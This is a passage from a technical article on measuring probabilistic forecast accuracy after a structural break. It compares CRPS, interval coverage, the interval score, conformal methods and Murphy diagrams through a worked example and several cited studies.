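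Arnold and colleagues avoid this with isotonic regression, which requires only that higher forecasts lead to recalibrated distributions that are at least as high. But it also overfits short samples. If a forecaster's means vary slightly and at random around 80, and the forecasts otherwise match Ideal, true miscalibration and discrimination are practically zero. Over twelve months, though, the method would on average produce a miscalibration of 0.73 and a discrimination of 0.49, because it can always find some apparent order in the noise. Forecasts with different spreads make this worse, since their distribution functions cross and the method cannot rank them as higher or lower.

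The choice of method also matters in larger samples. Arnold and colleagues report miscalibration estimates of 0.08, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.34 mm from four workable methods for one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts at Frankfurt in 2015 and 2016, which had a CRPS of 0.75 mm. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2013) simulated sets of 250 probability forecasts for a yes-or-no event. The usual estimates of miscalibration and discrimination were on average 9% and 11% too high. A correction brought both within 4% of the true values, but corrected estimates can be negative in a single sample.

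*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* proposes recalibrating with a straight line instead, which overfits less and allows significance tests. But its theory assumes a long sample and stationary forecasts and outcomes, so a window that includes the transition would violate the stationarity assumption. With only one year of data after the shift, it is safer to plot the errors and report the CRPS alongside bias and coverage.

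### Few quantiles

Many forecasters publish only a set of quantiles. Evaluators then approximate the CRPS by averaging the quantile loss over those quantiles and doubling it. The result is the weighted interval score (WIS), which can also be written in terms of the interval score described in the next section. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the WIS converges to the CRPS as the number of intervals grows.

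With few quantiles, the approximation depends on which levels the forecaster supplies. For Ideal, the expected CRPS is 2.82, but the approximation gives 3.09 with the nine deciles from 10% to 90% and 2.50 with only the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Scores are therefore comparable only if all forecasters are scored on the same levels. If the only level is the median, the score equals the MAE and does not depend on spread.

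Machine-learning papers often report a weighted quantile loss, which typically divides the total quantile loss by the sum of the outcomes' absolute values. This doesn't change how forecasts rank within a period, because they all have the same divisor. But if outcomes fall from 100 to 80, the same quantile loss gives a 25% higher score.

### Small ensembles and the fair CRPS

Other forecasters supply an ensemble, a set of *m* simulated outcomes. The ordinary CRPS treats the ensemble as the full forecast distribution, with probability 1/m on each member. Its average distance between pairs of members includes each member's zero distance from itself, so the amount subtracted for spread is too small.

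If an ensemble's m members are independent draws from the ideal distribution, its expected CRPS is (1 + 1/m) times that of the distribution itself. In the running example, using four members raises the expected score from 2.82 to 3.53. With three members, the Ideal forecast would score 3.76, slightly worse than the 3.73 for the Partly adjusted forecast with a hundred members.

The fair CRPS corrects this by leaving out the zero distances:

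(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − [1/(2m(m − 1))] Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The expected value of the fair CRPS does not depend on the ensemble size *m*. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate ten-member ensembles from a machine-learning weather model. The model was trained with an "almost fair" version of the score on four members.

The correction also matters for the Hungarian wind forecasts, where Baran and colleagues compared an 11-member ensemble with a continuous distribution. The width of the original intervals suggests that the ensemble's small size added roughly 0.04 to its CRPS, which would be more than a third of the reported improvement.

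The fair CRPS evaluates the distribution from which the ensemble is drawn. If users receive only the ten members and treat them as the whole forecast, the ordinary CRPS better reflects the forecast they use. The fair correction is also wrong for published quantiles, because those are not random draws.

### Series of different sizes

As with MAE, large or volatile series dominate an average CRPS. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out that an ideal normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π. A series with ten times the noise therefore contributes ten times as much to the average, even if the forecasts are equally good.

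One remedy is to divide each series' CRPS by its pre-shift naive error, the frozen denominator of MASE. In the running example, this gives Ideal a score of 2.82/5.64, or 0.50. The scaled score is easier to interpret because a forecast that matches the true distribution scores 0.50 on any series of independent values whose noise did not change.

The scale used to normalize CRPS must not depend on the forecast or on anything unknown at the forecast origin. Bosse and colleagues warn that dividing each score by the later outcome can make it improper, which is the same problem as in the forecaster's dilemma. Dividing by the forecast's own mean may also make the score improper.

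Another remedy is to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before calculating the CRPS. The score then measures relative error, and for an epidemic it reflects how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate. This works best if the noise is proportional to the level. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself produces an improper score, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models scored best under it.

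They tested the log transformation on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models in 32 European locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022. On the original scale, the WIS grew almost in proportion to the forecast level, which supports the use of logarithms. The transformation mostly preserved the ranking of the models for individual forecasts. It changed their relative average scores considerably, although the combined forecast stayed first. The log scale penalized forecasts more heavily for missing the start of a rise and less heavily for missing the fall after a peak. The choice of scale could therefore change which model appears best after a shift.

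Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count. A smaller constant gives more weight to low counts, and with 0.001, the smallest locations had the most weight. The constant matters most after a shift towards zero, such as the fall in measles cases after the vaccine, because most counts are then small.

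## Interval calibration: coverage, width and the interval score

The CRPS scores the whole forecast distribution, but many people act on an interval. A hospital might staff for the top of an 80% interval and would want to know how often admissions stay inside it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. Evaluators compare it with the nominal share, the share the forecaster stated. The 80% intervals in the running example have the following expected coverage.

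| Forecast | Coverage | Outcomes below the interval | Outcomes above the interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 80% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adjusted but wide | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Partly adjusted | 67% | 31.5% | 1.9% |
| Unchanged | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Unchanged but wide | 80% | 19.9% | 0.0% |

The Unchanged but wide forecast has exactly the right coverage even though its centre is 20 points too high. Its interval runs from 75.8 to 124.2. The lower end is just low enough to include four fifths of the outcomes, and the rest fall below it. The upper end is far above every outcome.

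Reporting the two miss rates separately shows that both ends of the interval are too high. A calibrated central 80% interval should miss about 10% of outcomes on each side, but this one misses 20% below and none above. Someone who planned capacity with the upper end would prepare for 124 when outcomes rarely exceed 90.

Checking coverage at other levels also helps. The 50% interval of the same forecast runs from 87.3 to 112.7 and contains only 7% of outcomes, while its 95% interval contains nearly all of them. The 80% interval has the correct coverage only because the example's standard deviation of 18.9 was chosen to produce it.

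### The probability integral transform

A histogram of probability integral transform (PIT) values shows calibration at all levels at once. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, the PIT value is F(y), the forecast probability of a value at or below y. If the forecast distribution is correct and continuous, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the histogram is flat. An outcome is inside the central 80% interval when its PIT value is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the interval's coverage is the share of PIT values in that range.

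The shape of the PIT histogram shows what is wrong with a forecast. For the Unchanged but wide forecast, about 95% of the PIT values are between 0.06 and 0.29, which clearly shows that the forecast is too high. For the Adjusted but wide forecast, about 95% are between 0.26 and 0.74, so the histogram has a hump in the middle. If a forecast had the right centre but too little spread, the values would cluster near 0 and 1.

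The PIT needs a small change for count data. If a forecast gives zero cases a 40% chance, every week without cases has a PIT value of 0.4, and the histogram cannot be flat even for a perfect forecast. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) defines a randomized version that spreads each value over the jump in the distribution function. For a week with zero cases, the evaluator would draw a random number between 0 and 0.4. The randomization also matters after a shift towards zero, as in the measles data.

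### Calibration on average and in particular circumstances

A flat PIT histogram does not prove that a forecast is good. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, show this by simulating 10,000 cases. Each outcome is normal with standard deviation 1 around a mean that varies from case to case. For each case, one forecaster picks at random among three assistants who all know the mean. The first adds 0.5 to it, the second subtracts 0.5, and the third reports the right mean with a standard deviation of 1.3. Every forecast is wrong, but the PIT histogram of all 10,000 looks flat.

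Under the normal distribution, the coverage of their 80% intervals is about 75% for each of the first two assistants and 90% for the third, which averages almost exactly 80%. An evaluator who knew which assistant had made each forecast could find the errors by calculating each assistant's coverage separately.

Combining data from before and after a shift can have the same effect. Suppose 80% intervals cover 88% of outcomes in 48 quiet months and 48% in the 12 months after a shift. Overall coverage is then 80%, although the intervals missed more than half of the outcomes after the shift. Evaluators should report post-shift coverage separately, and perhaps also by horizon. The groups must be based on information available at the forecast origin, for the reasons given earlier.

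The strongest standard that Resin and colleagues discuss is auto-calibration, which requires that among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. They note that this is hard to check except for yes-or-no events, so evaluators use weaker checks such as the PIT. Auto-calibration depends only on the forecasts and outcomes, while a stricter standard also conditions on other variables, such as the season or the time since a policy took effect.

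Calibrated forecasts can also be imprecise. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, another forecaster always issues the overall distribution of outcomes, like the uninformed forecaster described earlier. This forecaster's 80% intervals have the right coverage but are 41% wider than those of someone who knows the mean. Narrower forecast distributions are sharper, whatever the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. This is a sensible goal, but it does not specify how much miscalibration is worth accepting for a narrower interval.

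### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For a central interval from *l* to *u* with a nominal miss rate of α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l,

(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u,

and simply u − l if the outcome is inside. Lower is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each point by which an outcome misses the interval costs 10 points. For a 95% interval, each point costs 40.

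This multiplier makes the score proper, for much the same reason that the median minimises the expected absolute error. Raising the lower end by a small amount narrows the interval by that amount but adds 2/α times as much to the penalty for every outcome below it. The two effects balance when the probability of such an outcome is α/2, which is 10% for an 80% interval. The same argument applies to the upper end.

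According to its documentation, the R function *interval_score* can return the width and the penalties for over-prediction and under-prediction separately. An outcome below the interval counts as over-prediction. In the running example, the expected width and penalties are as follows:

| Forecast | Width | Over-prediction penalty | Under-prediction penalty | Interval score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
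| Ideal | 12.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 17.5 |
| Adjusted but wide | 38.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| Partly adjusted | 12.8 | 10.2 | 0.3 | 23.3 |
| Unchanged | 12.8 | 136.0 | 0.0 | 148.8 |
| Unchanged but wide | 48.4 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.0 |

The Unchanged but wide forecast has the same coverage as Ideal but about three times the interval score, mostly because of its width. Partly adjusted covers only 67% of outcomes but scores much better than Adjusted but wide, which covers nearly all of them. Most of Partly adjusted's misses are small, so they add less to the score than the extra width would.

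The interval score uses only the two ends of the forecast interval and does not depend on where an outcome falls within it. The weighted interval score described earlier partly fixes this by combining interval scores at several levels with the absolute error of the median. It weights each interval score by α/2 and the absolute error by ½, then divides the total by the number of intervals plus ½. With only the 80% interval and the median, Ideal scores (0.1 × 17.5 + 0.5 × 3.99)/1.5, or 2.50, which is the three-quantile approximation of its CRPS given earlier.

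### Wide intervals after a level break

A shift in the training data can make intervals far too wide. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a time-series foundation model that Google released in August 2026. The study used 7,200 series simulated from nine known processes, so the model could not have seen the data during training. The series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, and each method forecast the next 12. The classical methods were the seasonal naive forecast, the Theta method, automatic versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and a combination of the last three. Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, methods and measures before producing any forecasts. They compared 80% intervals because TimesFM-3's outermost quantiles are 10% and 90%.

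One of the nine processes has a level that drifts slowly and then jumps by ten standard deviations of the noise, or 20 points. The jump comes 70% of the way through the training data, so the shortest series have about seven training observations at the new level and the longest about 60. The test therefore measures how well methods learn from a shift in the training data, since none could have forecast a jump in the test period.

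| Level-break process, 80% intervals | Classical methods | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage | 97% to 99.9% | 83% to 89% |
| Width, scaled by the naive error | 4.8 to 10.4 | 3.0 to 5.1 |

TimesFM-3 also had the best interval score at every length. Ebrahim and colleagues attribute the wide classical intervals to the jump, which inflates the estimated variance. A rough calculation supports this for short series. Changes between consecutive observations in this process normally have a standard deviation of about 2.9. A single 20-point jump raises the estimate to about 5 in the shortest series, which has 23 changes, but only to about 3.2 in the longest, which has 199. The classical intervals for the longest series must therefore also be wide for other reasons. A forecaster could reduce the inflation by excluding the jump when estimating the variance.

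TimesFM-3's advantage may not carry over to other data. Its training data included synthetic series, and such collections often contain level shifts, so it may have learned this kind of process. On 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, its 80% intervals covered 76.5% of outcomes, against 80.1% for the classical combination, though its average quantile loss was slightly lower (0.363 against 0.365). In the simulation, its overall coverage was 80% to 83% depending on the length of the series, but coverage for individual combinations of process and length ranged from 58% to 92%.

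### Similar point forecasts, different coverage

Two methods can have nearly the same point accuracy but very different coverage. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* uses Airbnb data on how many months ahead customers book. Each observation consists of ten shares that add up to one. After March 2020, bookings moved towards shorter lead times. The paper compares the sudden-step model mentioned earlier with one in which the shift builds up gradually, at a speed estimated from the data. Both produced one-month-ahead forecasts from seven origins in each of four regions, between July 2020 and January 2021.

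| Bookings, one month ahead | Sudden step | Gradual shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance between forecast and actual shares | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| MAE of the shares | 0.0188 | 0.0173 |
| Energy score | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| Coverage of 80% intervals | 66.1% | 79.6% |

The two models differ by only about 1% on the paper's main measure of point accuracy, a distance based on the logarithms of the shares, but their coverage differs by 13.5 percentage points, in the same direction in every region. The model with the sudden step left out the uncertainty about how far the transition had progressed. Three and six months ahead, its coverage fell below 58%, while the gradual model's was 75%.

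However, the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several variables at once, is the same for both models. Better coverage therefore did not improve that score, perhaps because the misses were small or because the extra width offset the benefit of better coverage. An evaluator would need the interval score to judge whether the extra width was worthwhile.

The gap also did not recur in the paper's second dataset, on how long guests stayed in three regions. There the share of long stays rose sharply and then partly fell back. The model with the sudden step covered 83.0% of outcomes and the gradual model 85.7%, a difference of only four outcomes out of 147 (21 origins times seven shares). The benefit of modelling a gradual transition probably depends on whether the shift continues in one direction.

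### Coverage during COVID-19 surges

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on coverage during rapid change. It evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the one-week-ahead intervals from the main ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, covered fewer than half of the outcomes across states and territories. Repeated failures like these led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stop posting case forecasts in December 2021.

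Lopez and colleagues also found that the misses were mostly on one side, with teams generally forecasting too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling. A baseline that repeated the last weekly count beat most teams in both phases. Like Unchanged but wide, it did not predict the change but did better because its intervals were wider.

They assigned each week to a phase by the estimated reproduction number for the week being forecast, which the forecasters could not have known. As in the traffic-speed study, such labels can lower coverage in the hardest group even for a calibrated forecast. But the labels can't explain the low coverage over the whole period, when no team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at the national, state or county level, and some teams' 95% intervals covered as little as 23%.

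Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at all of these levels. That team submitted forecasts for about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Its coverage might well have been lower if it had continued, so coverage is comparable only between forecasters who predicted the same dates.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* set its evaluation period in advance. Its organisers registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, and then scored 13 teams through the onset of the second wave. The intervals again tended to cover too few outcomes. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the US ensemble's 95% intervals covered 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead in the second season, and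 that coverage fell during rapid change.

Some forecasts did better, but their results are weaker evidence about surges. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes an ensemble that tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred. In the paper's examples from autumn 2022, the observed peaks still fell inside the four-week intervals, but one interval for Victoria was extremely wide because a single, very uncertain model contributed to it. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reports coverage close to nominal for US COVID-19 forecasts. That result combines all dates, states and horizons, so good coverage in quiet weeks could offset poor coverage in surges.

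### Adaptive conformal inference

One remedy for low coverage is to widen the intervals after misses and narrow them after hits. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple method that works with any point forecast. In its basic form, the forecaster starts with a list of past absolute errors and a working miss rate *a*, initially equal to the target α. The interval extends from the point forecast in both directions by the 1 − *a* quantile of the past errors. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the working rate:

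aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome was outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size chosen in advance.

With a target miss rate of 0.2 and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01. Five misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.2 to zero. At zero, the interval extends to the largest past error, and below zero it becomes infinite.

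Suppose a forecaster in the running example keeps predicting 100 after the shift and uses only the errors from the 60 months before it. The next year would typically go as follows.

| Month after the shift | Working miss rate | Interval around 100 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 20% | ±6.4 | Miss |
| 2 | 16% | ±7.0 | Miss |
| 3 | 12% | ±7.8 | Miss |
| 4 | 8% | ±8.8 | Miss |
| 5 | 4% | ±10.3 | Miss |
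| 6 | 0% | about ±13 | Miss |
| 7–10 | −4% to −1% | infinite | Hits |
| 11 | 0% | about ±13 | Miss |
| 12 | −4% | infinite | Hit |

Coverage over the year is 5 out of 12, and all five hits come from infinite intervals, which are uninformative. Adding each new error to the list would help, since the finite interval would usually reach 80 by the fifth or sixth month. Updating the point forecast would help more, because the main problem is where the interval is centred.

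The method does have a guarantee that holds for any data, including data with regime shifts. The working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because an infinite interval cannot miss and an empty one cannot hit. Adding up the updates over T periods then gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ [max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ] / (Tγ).

For twelve months in the example, the right-hand side is (0.8 + 0.05)/(12 × 0.05), or 1.42. This bound guarantees nothing, because a miss rate can never differ from 0.2 by more than 0.8. The bound guarantees a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target only after 340 months, or more than 28 years. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the interval width more volatile.

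Even a long-run guarantee applies only to average coverage over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the guarantee conformal methods offer when the data do not shift. A method with an 80% target could achieve the right average by issuing infinite intervals in 80% of periods and empty ones in the rest, so evaluators still need to report width.

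With enough data, the method can work well. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a 90% coverage target. Average coverage over 500-trading-day windows differed from 90% by about as much as would be expected from chance alone. A version with a fixed miss rate missed the target badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. However, a 500-day window is too long to show what happened in the first weeks of a shift.

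The *Tutorial for time series* for MAPIE, a Python package, shows the delay. It uses hourly electricity demand in Victoria and subtracts 2 GW from the second half of the test week. The intervals widen about a day late, because the quantiles change only after enough new errors accumulate. A day is 24 observations here, which would be two years in monthly data.

### Coverage estimated from twelve outcomes

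Coverage is a very rough measure over a single year. A perfectly calibrated 80% interval will contain 9.6 of 12 outcomes on average. If the outcomes are independent, it will contain 7 or fewer about 7% of the time, so an observed coverage of 58% is compatible with a true coverage of 80%. Dependence between errors would make such results more common.

An evaluator is more likely to make the reverse mistake and miss an interval that is too narrow. The Partly adjusted forecast has a true coverage of 67%, but it would still have 8 or more hits in 63% of years, so an evaluator who treated 7 or fewer hits as a sign of a problem would usually miss it. It takes about 36 months for the gap between 67% and the nominal 80% to reach two standard errors. Higher nominal levels are even harder to check. A calibrated 95% interval contains all 12 outcomes in 54% of years, and an interval with a true coverage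 of 90% still does so in 28%.

The interval score accounts for the size of each miss, but it is also noisy because a few outcomes outside the interval contribute much of its variation. For Ideal, the twelve-month average score has an expected value of 17.5 and a standard error of about 3.8.

The separate miss rates are useful in principle, but twelve months provide few misses. The "Unchanged but wide" forecast would typically have two or three, all below the interval. Even a calibrated forecast with two misses would have both on the same side half the time. Comparing the outcomes with the median uses all twelve months and is far more informative for this forecast. All twelve outcomes would nearly always be below its median of 100. If the median were right, that would happen in only one year in 4,096.

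## Why the measures rank the same forecasts differently

The table collects the expected scores of the five example forecasts. MASE uses the pre-shift denominator, and coverage refers to the 80% intervals.

| Forecast | Bias | MAE | MASE | CRPS | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 0 | 3.99 | 0.71 | 2.82 | 80% | 17.5 |
| Adjusted but wide | 0 | 3.99 | 0.71 | 4.15 | over 99.9% | 38.4 |
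| Partly adjusted | +4 | 5.20 | 0.92 | 3.70 | 67% | 23.3 |
| Unchanged | +20 | 20.0 | 3.5 | 17.19 | 0.3% | 148.8 |
| Unchanged but wide | +20 | 20.0 | 3.5 | 12.45 | 80% | 54.0 |

No forecast beats Ideal on any measure, but the order of the others varies. Ideal, Partly adjusted and Unchanged, which all have a standard deviation of 5, rank in that order in every column. Every reversal therefore involves at least one of the two wide forecasts.

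MAE and bias rank "Adjusted but wide" above "Partly adjusted" because they don't measure spread. CRPS and the interval score reverse the order because tripling the standard deviation worsens both scores more than a 4-point bias does.

Unchanged but wide ties with Ideal on distance from nominal coverage. It ranks ahead of Partly adjusted, whose coverage is 13 points too low, and Adjusted but wide, whose coverage is 20 points too high. A wrong centre can bring the coverage of an overly wide interval closer to its nominal level. Moving the centre of Unchanged but wide from 100 to 80 would remove a 20-point bias, but the interval would then contain practically every outcome, so its coverage would be further from the nominal level.

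### When the rankings must agree

As explained earlier, MAE and MASE always agree on a single series with a single denominator.

MAE and CRPS also give the same ranking, in expectation, when forecasts and outcomes are normal and the forecasts have equal spread and differ only in bias. The CRPS then gives every forecast the same credit for spread, so the ranking depends only on the average distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome, which grows with the size of the bias, as MAE does. The interval score gives the same ranking because all the intervals are equally wide. The CRPS therefore adds little information when comparing several point forecasts with the same spread around each, although over a single year the measures may rank two close forecasts differently by chance.

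### Why proper scores can disagree

Some rankings reverse because a measure, such as bias or coverage, is not a proper score. Improper scores can mislead even with plenty of data. In a simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), the CRPS and the logarithmic score ranked five forecasters in the expected order. But an improper score gave the top rank to a forecaster who systematically predicted failures too early, and that forecaster's lead was statistically significant.

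But proper scores can also disagree. Suppose another forecaster issues a mean of 86 with a standard deviation of 5. Its expected CRPS is 4.74, worse than the 4.15 for Adjusted but wide, but its interval score is 30.9, better than 38.4. The interval score penalises Adjusted but wide for the full width of its interval every month, while it penalises the forecast of 86 mainly for outcomes below its interval's lower bound of 79.6. Both scores are proper, so propriety alone cannot determine which forecast is better.

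Under any proper score, forecaster A's expected score is at least as good as forecaster B's if A knows everything B knows and issues the ideal forecast given A's information. Across all cases in which A has the same information, B's forecast is also the same, because B knows nothing that A does not. The outcomes in those cases follow A's forecast distribution, so by the definition of a proper score, no other distribution has a better expected score. A therefore does at least as well as B in each set of cases, and so also on average over everything A might know.

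Holzmann and Eulert proved this for two ideal forecasters in *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014). *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) cites an extension by Tsyplakov that requires only the better-informed forecaster to be ideal.

The expectation covers everything the forecaster did not know, including the size of the shift. Adjusted but wide suits the forecaster described earlier, who was unsure how large the fall would be. Over many interventions whose sizes varied as that person expected, it would have an average CRPS of 8.5, compared with 10.2 for Partly adjusted. When the fall is exactly 20 points, Partly adjusted scores better, at 3.70 compared with 4.15. The results of a single shift can therefore favour a forecast that would have a worse average score over many shifts.

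In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) proves that all suitable scores rank two forecasts the same way when three conditions hold. One forecaster's information must include the other's, both must use correctly specified models, and neither model may contain estimation error. The proof covers forecasts of means, quantiles and whole distributions, and Patton gives examples where different scores reverse the ranking when any one condition fails.

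Most of these examples use a family of losses that are all lowest, in expectation, when the forecast is the true mean. Squared error is in the middle of the family, and the losses on either side penalise errors in one direction more heavily. When the models are misspecified, repeating the last value beats averaging the last two under squared error but loses under the more lopsided losses. Estimation error can also reverse the ranking. With only 36 observations for fitting, a model that uses all five relevant past values beats one that uses two of them under squared error but loses under the more lopsided losses.

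The example in which the forecasters have separate information resembles a regime shift. The outcome is the sum of a frequent small shock of +1 or −1, a crisis that lowers it by 5 in 5% of periods, and noise. One forecaster sees only the small shocks, the other sees only the crises, and both make the best possible use of what they see. If each reports the summary of their forecast distribution that minimizes the expected score, Patton's numbers imply the following values.

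| Forecaster | Squared error | MAE | CRPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sees the small shocks | 2.19 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| Sees the crises | 2.00 | 1.17 | 0.81 |

Squared error gives more weight to rare large misses, so it favours the forecaster who anticipates crises. Neither forecaster has made a mistake, and more data would not resolve the difference in ranking.

The ranking of full predictive distributions can also depend on the measure. Patton simulated data resembling daily stock returns, whose true distribution has a long left tail. A normal distribution fitted to the last 100 values had a better CRPS than the empirical distribution of the same values, but the empirical distribution scored better on a threshold-weighted CRPS that emphasised the left tail.

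All three conditions are likely to fail after a shift. A model of the old regime is misspecified, a model of the new one is estimated from few observations, and forecasters often follow different news. One may read court filings while another watches the monthly figures.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, consider an outcome that is the sum of four independent shocks with the same distribution and mean zero. A forecaster who knows two of the shocks beats one who knows only one of the others, under every suitable loss for the mean, even though the two share no information. They also show that one imperfect forecast can beat another under every such loss. But their framework requires the joint behaviour of forecasts and outcomes to stay the same over time, so it does not apply to a transition period.

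### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram can show whether one point forecast beats another under every suitable loss. For forecasts of the median, Ehm and colleagues use an elementary score at each threshold θ. The score is ½ if the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of θ, and zero otherwise. Someone who acts only when the forecast exceeds θ would have made the wrong decision when the score is ½, and only then.

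Ehm and colleagues prove that, apart from technical exceptions, every loss suited to the median is a weighted sum of these elementary scores, with no negative weights. The diagram plots the average elementary score against the threshold θ, with one curve per forecaster. A forecaster whose curve is never above the other's does at least as well under every suitable loss, but if the curves cross, each forecaster does better under some losses. The area under a curve is half the MAE, so comparing MAEs gives every threshold equal weight.

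In the running example, the curves for forecasts of 80 and 84 differ only at thresholds between those two values. At 82, the forecast of 80 is on the wrong side in 34% of months and the forecast of 84 in 66%. The forecast of 80 is better throughout this range, so its lead does not depend on choosing MAE as the measure. But the curves for 76 and 84, which have the same MAE, cross at 80. The forecast of 84 is better for decisions with thresholds between 76 and 80, and the forecast of 76 is better for those between 80 and 84.

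A single average score can hide which forecast is better at which thresholds. Taggart simulated two forecasting systems with nearly the same mean squared error, but one was clearly better at thresholds below 10 and the other at thresholds above 10.

Ehm and colleagues applied the method to two surveys of US inflation expectations over 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. Because these were forecasts of the mean, the elementary score also depends on how far the outcome was from the threshold. Professional forecasters did better at low thresholds and consumers at high ones, perhaps because consumers' forecasts were closer to the high inflation before 1992. However, the confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold. For recession probabilities over 186 quarters, the professionals beat a statistical model at every threshold, partly because they had more recent information.

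The diagram for the median cannot distinguish the Ideal and Adjusted but wide forecasts, because both have a median of 80. An evaluator can draw a separate diagram for each quantile. At the median, Adjusted but wide beats Partly adjusted under every suitable loss. At the 90% quantile, Partly adjusted wins under every suitable loss, because both forecasts are too high and its 90.4 is closer to the correct 86.4 than Adjusted but wide's 99.2. At the 10% quantile, the two forecasts are on opposite sides of the correct value, and the curves cross, so neither wins under every suitable loss. Which forecast is better therefore depends on the quantile the user needs.

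No comparably simple check seems to exist for all proper scores of a whole distribution. Ehm and colleagues point out that the family of elementary scores becomes unmanageable once there are more than two possible outcomes. Short samples are also a problem. In about 39% of years, more than half of the twelve outcomes would be above 80, so the diagram would not show the forecast of 80 beating 84 throughout.

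### Reporting everything or naming a primary measure

Reporting every measure helps with diagnosis, since a good MAE with a poor CRPS suggests that the forecast's spread is wrong. But it lets forecasters advertise whichever measure suits them. With Ideal excluded, three of the four remaining forecasts come first on at least one measure: Adjusted but wide on MAE and bias, Partly adjusted on CRPS and the interval score, and Unchanged but wide on coverage. Averaging the measures does not help either. Patton warns that an average can hide a real advantage on the one measure that matters.

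Evaluators can prevent this by naming one primary measure before the outcomes are known and treating the others as diagnostics. Patton argues that announcing only the summary they want, such as the mean, is not enough, because an imperfect model must be inaccurate somewhere and the score determines where errors are penalized least. When Patton fits a straight line to a curved relationship, a score that gives more weight to low forecasts produces a flatter line, which fits better at the low end and worse at the high end. A forecaster who knows the score can fit the model to it, although Patton adds that doing so is not always best in small samples.

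Ehm and colleagues agree that evaluators should disclose the score when they reward forecasters, but say this is not always possible. A national weather centre, for example, serves many users whose costs differ and are sometimes confidential. The CRPS is a reasonable primary measure in such cases. Ehm and colleagues show that it adds up the elementary scores for all quantiles and thresholds with equal weight, so it roughly represents a wide range of users. Equal weighting is still a choice, and a user with one specific decision may need different weights.

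### Letting the decision choose

If the forecasts serve a known decision, the consequences of different forecast errors can determine the primary measure. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends matching the score to the decision, especially in small samples.

Suppose the series in the running example is monthly demand for a perishable product, and the shop loses 1 for each unsold unit and 9 for each unit it runs short. The order with the lowest expected cost is the 90% quantile of demand, so the matching measure is the quantile loss at that level. A finance office using the same forecasts needs only the total for the year, whose expected value is 960. Errors in different months can cancel in that total, so the relevant measure is the error in the annual total, which is twelve times the bias.

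| Forecast | Stock ordered | Expected monthly cost | Expected error in annual total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 86.4 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Adjusted but wide | 99.2 | 19.2 | 0 |
| Partly adjusted | 90.4 | 10.7 | +48 |
| Unchanged | 106.4 | 26.4 | +240 |
| Unchanged but wide | 124.2 | 44.2 | +240 |

The shop should choose Partly adjusted over Adjusted but wide, and the finance office should do the opposite. Unchanged but wide is the worst forecast for the shop, even though it beats Unchanged on CRPS, coverage and the interval score. Its extra spread leads the shop to order more when demand has fallen. If demand had instead risen from 60 to 80, the same spread would have reduced the monthly cost from about 122 with Unchanged to about 10.

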